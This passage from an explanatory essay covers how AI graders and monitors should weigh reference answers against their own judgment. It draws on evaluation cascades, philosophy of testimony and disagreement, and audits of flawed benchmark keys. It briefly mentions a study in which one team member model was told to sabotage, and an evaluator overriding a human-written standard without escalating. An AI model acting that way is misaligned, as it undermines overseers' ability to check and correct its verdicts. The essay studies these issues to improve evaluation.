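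A designer who only wants to rank models needs less. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves that one judge's right-or-wrong verdicts can recover the true ranking, given enough data, if the judge does better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. With three or more score levels, recovering the ranking isn't guaranteed even under these conditions. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a judge's error rates often differ between models when it is related to some of them.

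A small set of trusted labels is worth paying for. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with a judge's verdicts on many items that have no human label, and uses the human labels to keep estimates of the judge's error rates within a plausible range. Estimating those rates separately for different levels of the judge's confidence worked best, reducing squared error in the final result by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

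### When review is worth its cost

Suppose a candidate gives the evaluator's own answer and the reference disagrees. If the reference is right 97% of the time (r = 0.97), the evaluator is right 90% of the time (e = 0.90), and the candidate's agreement adds no evidence, then marking the candidate wrong is an error 21% of the time and marking it right is an error 79% of the time. An evaluator that has to decide alone should therefore follow the reference. A review that always finds the truth would remove the remaining 21% risk, so it is worth up to about 21% of what a wrong verdict costs, or about $4.25 if a wrong verdict costs $20. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the limit falls to about $3.25.

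The limit is the error rate of the better of the two verdicts. It is 0.02 at e = 0.40, because the reference is nearly always right, rises to 0.49 when e equals r, and falls to 0.25 at e = 0.99. A designer with a small budget should therefore spend it on reviewing questions where the evaluator is about as reliable as the reference. An evaluator that is just unsure can follow the reference without asking for review.

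These figures weight a wrongly failed answer and a wrongly passed one equally, but a monitor's two errors are rarely equally bad. Suppose a company keeps a list of commands it considers harmless, and a monitor believes that one of them will delete customer records. A missed harm is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If p is the probability of harm, letting the command through has an expected loss of 20p and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Flagging has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 1/21, about 5%.

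If the monitor's belief has a 21% chance of being right, the expected loss on this scale is 4.2 for letting the command through and 0.79 for flagging it, so the monitor should flag it. About 79 out of 100 such flags will be false alarms, so the monitor should include the estimated chance of harm in the flag, and nobody should count the flag as a finding that the list is wrong.

The 21% may also be too low to justify a stronger response, such as blocking the command. If blocking a harmless command does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, blocking is better than doing nothing only when p is above one third. False alarms can also become more harmful, since reviewers who receive 79 of them for every 21 real problems may start to skim.

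### *Trust or Escalate* and its successors

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung et al., ICLR 2025) uses data instead of r and e to set the confidence threshold below which a judge escalates. Its method applies to judges that choose the better of two responses without a reference. The designer first runs the judge on comparisons that people have already judged, about 500 in the main experiments. The method then starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the verdicts above the threshold disagree with people, and calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate to allow for chance in a small sample. It keeps the lowest threshold reached before the bound exceeds the designer's limit.

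Suppose the limit on the disagreement rate is 10% and a threshold lets through 200 verdicts. If 12 of them differ from human judgments, the observed rate is 6% and the upper bound, at 90% confidence, is about 9%, so the threshold passes. If 16 differ, the observed rate is 8%, but the upper bound is about 11%, so the threshold fails.

The method guarantees, with a set probability (90% in the experiments), that accepted verdicts will agree with people at least as often as the designer asked. This holds for any judge if new cases come from the same source as the calibration set, but a judge with poor confidence estimates will accept few cases. To improve these estimates, Jung and colleagues show the model example judgments from several annotators, have it judge as each of them in turn, and average the results. This cut GPT-4-turbo's average gap between confidence and agreement from 22 points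 to under 10.

The full system is a cascade in which a cheap model judges first and passes the case to a stronger one if it isn't confident enough. If the last model isn't confident enough either, the system abstains. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade judged 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 handled only 17.5% of the judged cases. When GPT-4's confidence threshold was based on the observed error rate instead of the upper bound on that rate, it met the target in only 54% of the splits. People also disagreed with each other more on the cases where the system abstained, so at least some of those cases were hard for people too.

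The guarantee applies to the average over all accepted verdicts, so a grader could meet it while getting every conflict wrong. A designer who cares about conflicts needs to calibrate on them specifically. The rule for abstaining also needs to change when there is a reference, because the grader can often safely rely on the reference in the unsure cases that this system escalates.

Two successors appeared in 2026. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) also deals with pairs of responses, and presents each pair in both orders so that a preference for the first position lowers the judge's confidence. Its guarantee is somewhat weaker, since it limits the error rate on average over possible calibration sets. With a limit of 10%, the error rate among accepted verdicts was just under 10% in every test. The share of verdicts accepted ranged from 25% for the smallest judge on MT-Bench to 98% for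 a larger one on an easier benchmark.

The other successor, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), is closer to factual grading. Its judge decides whether an answer is true without seeing a reference. If it isn't confident, it searches the web and tries again, and if it still isn't confident, it leaves the case for a person. On NQ-Open, with a 20% limit on errors, searching raised the share of cases that one judge could settle from 7% to 82%. With a 5% limit, none of the judges could settle more than about 1%. The calibration labels came from comparing each answer with the dataset's reference, so the limit applies to disagreement with that reference, even where the reference is wrong.

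A second model is the cheapest reviewer, but often a poor one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested cascades that began with Jev, a cheap classifier that returns probabilities without explanation. Language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors on graded criteria, where independent judges would have repeated about 50%. A cascade also never escalates these errors, because Jev is confident about them. The cascades saved money, but those with low-priced language models as the second stage beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

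When there is a reference, a reviewer like this can make verdicts less accurate. In the earlier case where the candidate gave the evaluator's answer, suppose a second model supports that answer whenever it is right, but also 80% of the time when it is wrong. If the second model decides the conflict, 63% of the verdicts will be wrong, compared with 21% if the evaluator follows the reference. Even if it used no extra resources, such a review would help only if the second model repeated fewer than about 27% of the evaluator's mistakes.

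## Whether the standard should replace the evaluator's judgment or be combined with it

An evaluator that disagrees with a more reliable standard can set its own belief aside and adopt the standard's answer, or it can keep its belief as evidence and choose the answer that the belief and the standard together support. Philosophers have debated the same choice for people who rely on doctors, forecasters and friends, but their arguments apply only to evidential standards.

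### Trusting a source without credentials

Philosophers call anything a person learns from someone else's word "testimony." A reference answer is testimony in this sense, usually from an annotator the evaluator knows nothing about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main views of when a hearer may believe a speaker. Reductionists, including David Hume and Elizabeth Fricker, hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Hume still valued testimony, and Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018) quotes his remark that no species of reasoning is more common or more useful. But if hearers needed no positive reasons, they could believe a random blogger as long as nothing counted against the claim, and reductionists think that would be gullible.

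Non-reductionists, including Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge, hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is a defeater, a reason to think that the claim is false or the speaker unreliable. Coady's objection to some forms of reductionism is that nobody can check enough of what they hear. Someone who wants to check Alice's reports may have to rely on Bill, and then on Carly to check Bill. Critics of reductionism also argue that a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger.

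An evaluator typically sees each reference in a fresh prompt, with no memory of whether earlier entries in the key were correct. The reductionist test would therefore let it trust almost no key, while the non-reductionist test would let it trust one full of planted errors until an entry looked wrong. The designer can help by checking a sample of the key and reporting the result in the prompt. The evaluator still has no independent reasons to trust the key, because the report is also testimony, but the designer does have such reasons and decides how the evaluator will treat the key.

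Some non-reductionists, such as Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, add that a trusting hearer must stay alert for defeaters, or reasons to doubt what they are told. This is a sensible default for an evaluator, which can follow the reference while looking for specific signs that it may be wrong, such as an entry older than the event it concerns.

### Deferring to an expert's probabilities

Testimony theories deal with whether to believe a source at all. A second body of work uses probabilities to define how far to follow it. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, adapts a definition from Haim Gaifman (1988). To treat an adviser as an expert on some subject is to adopt whatever probability she has for any claim H within it:

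P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)

Here P stands for one's own probabilities and P′ for the adviser's. If a weather forecaster's probability of rain is 60%, one's own probability becomes 60%.

Elga points out that this involves deferring both to the forecaster's information and to her judgment about what the information supports. The philosopher Ned Hall gave the two cases names in 2004. A database expert deserves deference because she knows more, and an analyst expert because she is better at assessing evidence. The formula above is wrong for an analyst who lacks something one knows. In Elga's example, a man has secretly been seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, unaware of this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. He should adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls such an adviser a guru:

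P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

where X is one's extra information.

A 2023 answer key that names Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general is out of date, and its author would surely have corrected it on hearing of Mark Rutte's appointment. An evaluator that accepts "Rutte" as true today therefore still defers to the author's judgment and only adds information the author lacked. In a mathematics paper, however, the question contains all the relevant information, so the examiner can only be an expert in analysing it. An evaluator that gets a different result has no new information to add and has just done the calculation differently.

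The guru formula also works well for interpreting a specification that is meant as evidence. Suppose the author of a list of harmless commands included one that empties a temporary folder, but a monitor can see that on this server the folder holds the only copy of some customer records. The monitor should ask what the author would think of the command given what the folder holds.

Elga thinks complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable. If someone hears that a forecaster is confident it will rain eggplants, they should conclude that something is wrong with the forecaster.

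The first formula also has a more technical problem, which the philosopher David Lewis noted in 1980 and *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) set out to solve. Some experts are modest, meaning that they aren't certain theirs are the opinions to defer to. Anyone who supposes that such a person is the expert is certain of something the expert doubts, so they can't adopt all of the expert's probabilities. A popular repair is to adopt the probabilities the expert would have on learning that they are the expert, but this is too weak. *Deference Done Better* gives an example with two possibilities where, whichever is true, the supposed expert gives it only a 20% probability. A person who is undecided between the two can satisfy the repaired principle, even though anyone betting on the expert's advice would lose every time.

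They propose instead that deferring to an expert means preferring, for any decision, to have it made with the expert's probabilities and not one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

X is now any uncertain quantity, such as the payoff of a bet, E(X) is the expert's estimate of it, and E_π is one's own. If one learns that the expert's estimate is at least t, one's own estimate should also be at least t. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a new proof that this condition holds exactly when one expects the expert to be at least as accurate as oneself, on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

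Total Trust is weaker than Gaifman's condition because it doesn't require your probabilities to match the expert's. For example, an annotator might give each candidate answer either a 70% or a 30% chance of being correct, when 85% of the first group and 15% of the second are correct. A designer who knows this shouldn't adopt her 70%, but can safely let her decide, because her only error is underconfidence. If she gave a 99% chance to answers that were correct 60% of the time, Total Trust would fail, because she would accept bets that lose money on average.

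A bare answer key has this second fault to a small degree. An entry with no stated probability implies certainty, but even a good key is right only, say, 97% of the time. This does no harm in ordinary grading but can matter when one kind of error is much worse than the other, as with the list of harmless commands. Stating the 97% in the prompt fixes the problem, but only for an evaluator with no view of its own. Once the evaluator has an answer that differs from the reference, the difference is itself an X. In the previous section's main example, it lowered the chance that the reference was right from 97% to 76%.

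### Preemption and the track record

At 76%, the reference is still the better choice. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2012), extending Raz's account of practical authority to beliefs, holds that someone in this position should stop counting their own reasons altogether. On her view, an authority's testimony replaces a person's other reasons for or against a claim rather than adding to them. This view is called preemption, and Arnon Keren defends a version of it, as do Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann.

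The main argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose an evaluator disagrees with the key on 100 yes/no questions, and the key is right on 80 of them and the evaluator on the other 20. If the evaluator always follows the key, it gets 80 right. If it instead overrides the key on 20 of these questions picked at random, it will be right on about 4 of those 20 and 64 of the other 80, for a total of 68. Each random override loses 0.6 of a correct verdict on average, so any compromise between the two sources does worse than always following the key.

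This argument is sound if the evaluator can't tell one dispute from another. But suppose it can test its answer in some of them. For example, if the key lists 2,021 as prime, the evaluator can point out that 43 × 47 = 2,021. The same 100 disputes might then divide as follows.

| Disputes | Number | Key right | Evaluator right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator can test the answer | 20 | 4 | 16 |
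| It can't | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 20 |

An evaluator that overrides the key in the first group and follows it in the second gets 92 verdicts right. Its track record is as poor as before, but with preemption it would get 12 fewer right.

The choice depends on whether the evaluator has information about individual items that helps distinguish the key's errors from its own. A feeling of certainty often doesn't help. If the evaluator feels sure in 50 of the disputes and the key is right in 40 of those, its certainty hasn't identified the key's errors. Even a somewhat informative signal may not justify an override. If it picks out a group of disputes in which the key is right 60% of the time, following the key is still the better choice. But the designer can send that group for review before one in which the key is right 95% of the time, provided the evaluator hasn't discarded the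 reasons that distinguish the two groups.

Philosophers who reject preemption, among them Jennifer Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy, generally favour some form of the total evidence view. They treat an authority's testimony as a very strong reason, to be combined with the person's other reasons. Lackey's best-known objection concerns an otherwise reliable pastor who tells a member of the congregation that women are inherently inferior to men. Preemption implies that a listener who had given up all their own reasons would be justified in believing this. A medical rubric could similarly be accurate on 200 points but give credit for advising 40 grams of paracetamol a day, ten times the usual maximum. A grader that had discarded its own knowledge would reward that advice.

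Another objection, from Jäger and Dormandy, is that preemption cuts people off from the grounds of their beliefs. If the authority gives no reasons, someone who follows it loses their own reasons and gets none in return. Similarly, a grader that relies on an answer key without explanations has no reasons to give a student who asks why an answer is wrong.

The total evidence view also has a problem with double counting. Suppose the key's author and the evaluator both learned about a battle from the same encyclopedia article, and the evaluator misremembers the date. The author has already taken the article into account, so the evaluator shouldn't count its own recollection as a second source. Constantin and Grundmann make a related argument for preemption based on what they call source-sensitive defeat, in which an authority's opinion gives a layperson grounds to doubt the credibility of the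 source of their own reasons. This account fits the misremembered date well but fits 43 × 47 much less well, because anyone with a calculator can confirm the product without relying on the evaluator.

Language models may also be bad at combining opinions. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then take a majority vote. On five benchmarks, the teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when told who the expert was. In the transcripts, the models negotiated a middle position between expert and non-expert views. On another of the study's tasks, ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, earlier research had found that human teams match their expert once they know who it is. The models' tendency to compromise did have a benefit, as teams lost very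 little performance when one member was instructed to sabotage the work.

Grading against a key is different, because the grader can't debate with the key and three non-experts can't outvote it. But a prompt that tells a grader to "weigh the reference against your own knowledge" may produce the same kind of compromise. If a question has one right answer and the grader gives half credit because the reference conflicts with its own belief, the score is wrong whichever is right.

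### Lange's conditions for withholding deference

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies this debate to people deciding whether to trust an AI system over their own judgment or a human expert's. Lange argues that the objections to preemption are stronger for AI than for human authorities. A user who can't follow a system's reasoning may assume that it has already considered everything the user knows. AI systems also lack the signs by which people recognise a struggling expert, such as hesitation. Lange therefore proposes a total evidence view, in which a user defers by default to a system that has proved more reliable, but withholds or reconsiders that deference under any of four conditions. The table adapts these conditions to an evaluator with an answer key.

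| Lange's condition | Counterpart for an evaluator |
|---|---|
| The claim lies outside the system's validated domain | The question concerns a period, place or subject the key wasn't written for |
| There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors | Reviewers keep finding the same fault, such as lists that leave out correct answers |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | An official record, or a second key by an independent author, has another answer |
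| The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | The evaluator knows of an event that happened after the key's date |

If none of the conditions holds, the user defers. Lange presents this as integrating the AI's output with the user's own reasons, but those reasons affect the outcome only if they trigger one of the conditions. The rule is therefore close to preemption with a list of exceptions. This helps the designer of an evaluator, because a prompt can list the exceptions and people can check afterwards whether the evaluator applied them correctly, which is much harder with an instruction to integrate reasons.

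The fourth condition should be stricter when the AI is the one deferring. A person who overrules a diagnostic system usually has a definite fact in mind, such as an allergy missing from the records. A language model can, for almost any question, produce a plausible consideration that the key's author may have missed. If that were enough to justify an override, the model could override the key whenever it disagreed. The designer should require a fact that someone can date or check.

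The system under test shouldn't count as a second authority for the third condition, since it may share the evaluator's mistakes.

The opacity that worries Lange remains when the roles are reversed, since a bare reference answer includes no reasons and no indication of uncertainty. But it is much easier to fix, because a designer can often attach a worked solution or a source to each answer, while nobody can make a large model's reasoning fully transparent on request. The evaluator can then look for the step where it disagrees with the author.

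Lange also argues that the total evidence view supports human oversight, because people have to stay involved to notice when one of the conditions holds, and that this involvement preserves their skills. An evaluator that notices such a condition keeps the person involved if it escalates the case, but not if it overrides the key on its own. An override also requires whoever uses the score to trust an AI system over a standard that people wrote. By Lange's criteria, they should do so only if the evaluator has shown sustained accuracy in the field and someone keeps checking it. Lange thought in 2025 that few systems would easily qualify. Models have become far more capable since then, but the designer still has to carry out these checks for the subject in question.

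### Disagreement between equals

The track-record argument applies only when the authority is clearly more reliable than the person deferring. When the key and the evaluator are about equally reliable, the relevant literature is on peer disagreement, which concerns people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it but reach different conclusions.

Elga defends the equal weight view, on which two people who consider each other equally good judges should, when they disagree, each think the other just as likely to be right. He imagines two friends who judge a series of horse races and sometimes disagree about the winner. Suppose one friend were entitled to be 70% confident of being right in each dispute. After many disputes, that friend could conclude that their own judgment was better, without ever learning who won a race. Elga thinks this is absurd, and calls such reasoning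 "bootstrapping".

An evaluator can easily make this mistake when it checks a key against its own answers. In the previous section's main example, a key that was 97% accurate agreed with the evaluator on 873 of 1,000 questions, so the evaluator would find the key 87% accurate and itself perfect. A designer makes the same mistake by asking a model to audit a key and counting every disagreement as an error in the key.

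Elga extends the view to unequal parties. After learning of a disagreement, a person should be as confident of being right as they would have been beforehand, supposing that a disagreement of this kind would arise. For an evaluator and a key, the conflict formula gives this probability.

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. In one case, two people study the same evidence, which supports giving a hypothesis a probability of 0.2. One arrives at 0.2, while the other misjudges the evidence and arrives at 0.8. If they split the difference, both move to 0.5, and it no longer matters that one of them read the evidence correctly. In another case, the evidence supports 0.3, but both people misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. After splitting the difference, both hold 0.8, which seems reasonable on the equal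 weight view even though neither has any good reason to be that confident.

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen replies that a peer's disagreement is one piece of evidence, and responding to it properly doesn't repair earlier mistakes. The pair who settle on 0.8 are still unreasonable because of how they handled the evidence before they met. He also argues that conciliation doesn't always mean averaging. If a person is 92% confident of a conclusion and an equally able friend has independently become 91% confident of it, the person should become more than 92% confident, since the friend's result makes a mistake less likely.

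Christensen agrees with Kelly about third parties. If one peer arrives at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, an outsider who can read the evidence should end up below 0.5, because the evidence, which favors the lower figure, counts along with the two opinions. A human reviewer who receives an escalated case is in the outsider's position, and so should go back to the question and its sources, not merely decide whether the key or the model is usually more trustworthy.

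Kelly also argues that the equal weight view presupposes uniqueness, the claim that any body of evidence supports exactly one degree of confidence. If two people can reasonably hold slightly different opinions on the same evidence, he sees no reason for either to change their opinion. Christensen once thought the two issues were closely linked, but said in an interview with the website 3:16 that he now considers them pretty much separate. Reasonable differences also arise in grading. If a rubric's author would give an essay 7 out of 10 and the evaluator would give it 8, neither has necessarily made a mistake, and the difference isn't evidence that the rubric is faulty.

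According to Christensen, the two camps disagree about a principle he calls Independence. Under this principle, people deciding how much weight to give someone else's belief about a claim shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind their own initial belief about it. A grader breaks this rule if it reasons that the key is wrong, and can be ignored, because it lists X when the right answer is Y. This kind of reasoning would let it dismiss any source.

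Overriding the key on 2,021 can be compatible with independence, even though the factors come from the evaluator's own reasoning about the disputed question. Before anyone has seen the question, the designer can write a rule that the evaluator's answer stands if it names two factors and a calculator confirms their product. The designer can justify the override by the known reliability of this method, without relying on the evaluator's reasoning.

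Independence has less force when a dispute is part of a larger one. Elga describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she will expect Beth to be wrong about it, because she thinks Beth is wrong about the related questions. Elga accepts this, and uses it to explain why people needn't suspend judgment on every controversial subject. It would be a bad pattern for an evaluator, because the evaluator would defer least to the standards it disagreed with most. If it disagreed with ten points in a rubric about hateful language, it would treat those disagreements as reasons to ignore the eleventh. The designer can prevent this by estimating the rubric's reliability from outside evidence, such as verdicts from a separate panel of people.

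### The restaurant bill

Christensen's best-known example first appeared in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007). Two friends finish a meal, add a 20% tip, split the bill and round each share up to the nearest dollar. Both do the sum in their heads, and past calculator checks have shown that they are equally good at it. One gets $43 and the other $45. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that each should become much less confident and consider the two answers about equally likely. If each is normally right 95% of the time and they err independently, each answer has about a 49% chance of being right, and there is a small chance that both are wrong.

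Suppose the bill is $71 and comes to $85.20 with the tip, so each share is about $43. The friend, however, announces $430, about five times the total with the tip. It would be silly to treat $43 and $430 as equally likely, but the only reason to dismiss $430 may seem to be the calculation that Independence excludes.

The calculation isn't needed, because a share can't be larger than the total, and both friends would have agreed on this before the bill arrived. Elga gives a similar explanation for a milder case, in which the answers are $28 and $280. Before doing any arithmetic, a person would expect to be right in a dispute where the friend's answer looked insane. He adds that neither answer should be favored if the friend finds the person's answer just as insane and past disputes of this kind have gone either way about equally often. A share above the total is a stronger case because it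 doesn't depend on how either answer seems to anyone.

Ruling out the friend's answer of $430 removes it as evidence but doesn't prove that $43 is right, so the other person is left with their earlier confidence of about 95%. This matters for evaluators because their reliability varies widely between subjects. If the key gives a city as the name of a minor medieval ruler, the entry is certainly wrong. But an evaluator that is right about such rulers 40% of the time still has a 60% chance of being wrong, so it should escalate the case instead of substituting its own answer.

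In the hardest version for Christensen, the answers are again $43 and $45, but one diner has worked the sum out on paper, checked it and repeated it several times on a reliable calculator. The friend claims to have done the same. Many people feel that the diner should hardly change their mind, and critics such as Lackey and Ernest Sosa conclude that Independence is false. Christensen replies that two people this careful almost never get different results, so something odd must have happened. One of them may be joking, lying, drunk or only pretending to check. The diner can rule out most of these possibilities about themselves but not about the friend, and could have reasoned this way before seeing the bill.

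An evaluator has less of this private assurance. Christensen compares learning of a peer's disagreement to taking part in a trial of a drug that ruins people's algebra while leaving them feeling perfectly clear-headed. Someone with a 50% chance of having taken the drug should doubt their answers, however clear they seem. A model with a known weakness on some type of question is in much the same position. Repeating a calculation the same way won't help, but running it in code will, because the result no longer depends on the ability in doubt.

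The answer key given to Lee and colleagues' grader listed Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy. No careful annotator would make that mistake, so the most likely explanation is that someone entered the name on purpose, as the researchers had. A grader that reaches this conclusion has good reason to reject the entry as a fact about *The Jungle Book*. But it also has some reason to think that the task is to match the key, in which case the absurd entry still determines the verdict.

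## Checking the standard for errors and gaps

Few errors in real answer keys are as obvious as the Bing Russell example. A typical wrong entry is the right kind of answer in the right format, so a grader can't easily tell it from a correct one. The designer therefore has to look for errors before relying on the key.

### What a wrong reference does to a grader

Krumdick and colleagues measured the damage using 200 questions, 40 from MT-Bench and 160 that they wrote with experts in business and finance. Six models answered every question, producing 1,200 responses. Three analysts labelled each response using a correct reference, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases in which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

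Five of the models then acted as judges under five conditions: with no reference, a reference the judge had written itself, one written or corrected by a person, a wrong one, or a random one. People made the wrong references by changing the final answer in the correct ones while keeping the style. The random references were answers to other questions.

A judge's own reference helped only on questions it could already answer. When GPT-4o used its own reference to choose the more correct of two responses, its kappa with the analysts was 0.78 on those questions and 0.14 on the rest, compared with 0.51 and 0.28 with no reference. A human reference almost closed the gap, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.80. A good reference could also make up for a weak judge. When grading single responses, Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, reached 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own.

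The researchers also compared the types of reference using only the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. This let them include GPT-4o's own answers as human-checked references.

| Reference the judges saw | Kappa with the analysts |
|---|---|
| Written or corrected by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed by people | 0.61 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
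| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

The difference between the first two rows isn't statistically significant, which suggests that a reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it. Agreement was about the same with an irrelevant reference as with none, but a wrong reference cut it by more than half.

The likely reason is that a judge can tell when a reference is irrelevant. An answer about the accounting treatment of leased telephones clearly doesn't help grade a question about a triangle, so the judge can ignore it and rely on its own knowledge. A subtly wrong answer has no such obvious mismatch with the question. The error rates fit this explanation. Judges given wrong references seldom passed wrong responses but very often failed right ones, and random references didn't have this effect.

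The judges were also following instructions, since the prompt stated that the reference was always correct. A judge that followed this instruction perfectly when grading single responses would have failed nearly every correct one, and its kappa would have been about zero. Krumdick and colleagues looked at the responses that judges passed despite a wrong reference. Most of those verdicts were mistakes, but in some, GPT-4o identified the error and rejected the reference, as it did with the annuity. This happened too rarely for a designer to rely on a judge to catch errors in the reference.

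### How often answer keys are wrong

Of the 40 MT-Bench references in the study, all written by GPT-4, 15 were wrong or inconsistent. Keys written by human experts may not be much more accurate, judging by Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes an audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse compared the answers with published literature. One cause may be that the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answers fully.

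A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and several frontier models attempted each question eight times to show where their answers differed most from the key. The team accepted 668 items unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the repaired items needed a fix only to the worked solution. Where the team found a fault in the answer, the answer was usually wrong, and only occasionally incomplete, vague or badly formatted.

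One of the wrong answers concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share of the draft would be accepted if both models were the same. The key's answer was "less than 1", because computer chips can produce slightly different numbers when they do the same calculation in different ways. The correct answer for the algorithm is exactly 1.

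These repairs changed scores substantially. On the items where the team changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and it moved from third place to first among seven models. Over the whole benchmark, its accuracy rose from 33% to 43%. Some of the gain came from clearer questions. Models also helped with the checking, which may have biased the repairs towards answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions.

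GPT-5.2 also looked much less overconfident on the repaired items, with its calibration error falling from 63 to 28. A model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. A designer who tests an evaluator against a faulty key will therefore tend to underestimate the evaluator's reliability, and may then tell it to defer to that same key.

In coding benchmarks, the standard is a set of automated tests for the submitted code. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which models must fix real problems in public software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of them. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description.

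The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the task description. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers one bug but the tests cover three. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks had no faults, the overall rate would be 16%. That is still high for a benchmark that engineers had already cleaned up in 2024, with three reviewing each candidate task.

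Faults like these favour models that have seen the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers found 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The best frontier model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, it passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those have tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix, which is the opposite fault from requiring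 a particular function name.

Many apparent errors in an answer key are faults in the grading. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, reviewed the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, along with responses from a public leaderboard. About 30 of the questions were invalid as scored. Roughly 28 had a grading problem, one had a wrong answer in the key and one was ambiguous. The leaderboard's program took the last number in a response as its answer and compared it with the key, so it accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

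A language model would avoid most of these mistakes, which is a good reason to use one even when the key is perfect. Krumdick and colleagues used standard similarity measures to select whichever of two responses was closer to a correct reference. The best measure reached a kappa of 0.38 with the analysts, compared with 0.50 for the weakest language-model judge.

The audits show that a designer can't assume a typical error rate. About one in 100 of the GSM8K questions had a wrong key, compared with more than one in three of the MT-Bench references. Error rates can also differ between subjects within one benchmark. Some faults come from how people collected the questions. In a set of Thai exams, for example, text-recognition software misread a seven as a three, so the option listed in the key was no longer correct.

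### Wrong answers and missing answers

Other keys, like the Ohio list, leave out correct answers. Feng and colleagues compared human judgments of 624 answers with the verdicts of a judge that saw only the reference lists. The judge passed 5 wrong answers and failed 66 right ones. Most of those 66 errors came from incomplete lists. So for questions like these, a match with the list is strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

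Their own grader, FactForm, uses this asymmetry. It normally passes any answer that matches the list. If an answer doesn't match, FactForm compares it with a short note based on Wikipedia passages, and uses the model's own knowledge only if the note is inconclusive. The search uses only the question, so the answer being graded can't influence which passages it finds.

On fresh answers, FactForm's average strict error was 0.082, compared with 0.198 for a judge that gave right-or-wrong verdicts from the references alone. Its average lenient error was higher, at 0.073 compared with 0.027. FactForm is the better choice if both errors are equally harmful. A hospital that uses the scores to decide which model may advise patients might prefer the right-or-wrong judge, because it passes fewer wrong answers.

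Missing answers can also lead to bad decisions based on the scores. In a pilot, Feng and colleagues used exact matching to choose rules for adjusting a model's confidence in its answers. On a test set of 141 answers, exact matching rejected 42% of the correct ones, and the rules chosen with it set the model's confidence too low. A system that accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence would have accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 under these rules than with the model's original confidence, while rejecting only 8 more wrong ones. When the researchers repeated the study with new questions, the rules again did worse by human judgment, but the difference could have been due to chance.

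A designer should find out which fault an entry has before fixing it. If a list of accepted names lacks a common spelling, adding the spelling is enough. In the Ohio entry, though, adding "Columbus" would stop the grader from failing the correct answer, but the grader would still pass "Cleveland" until someone removed it.

### An optimizer that learned from inverted labels

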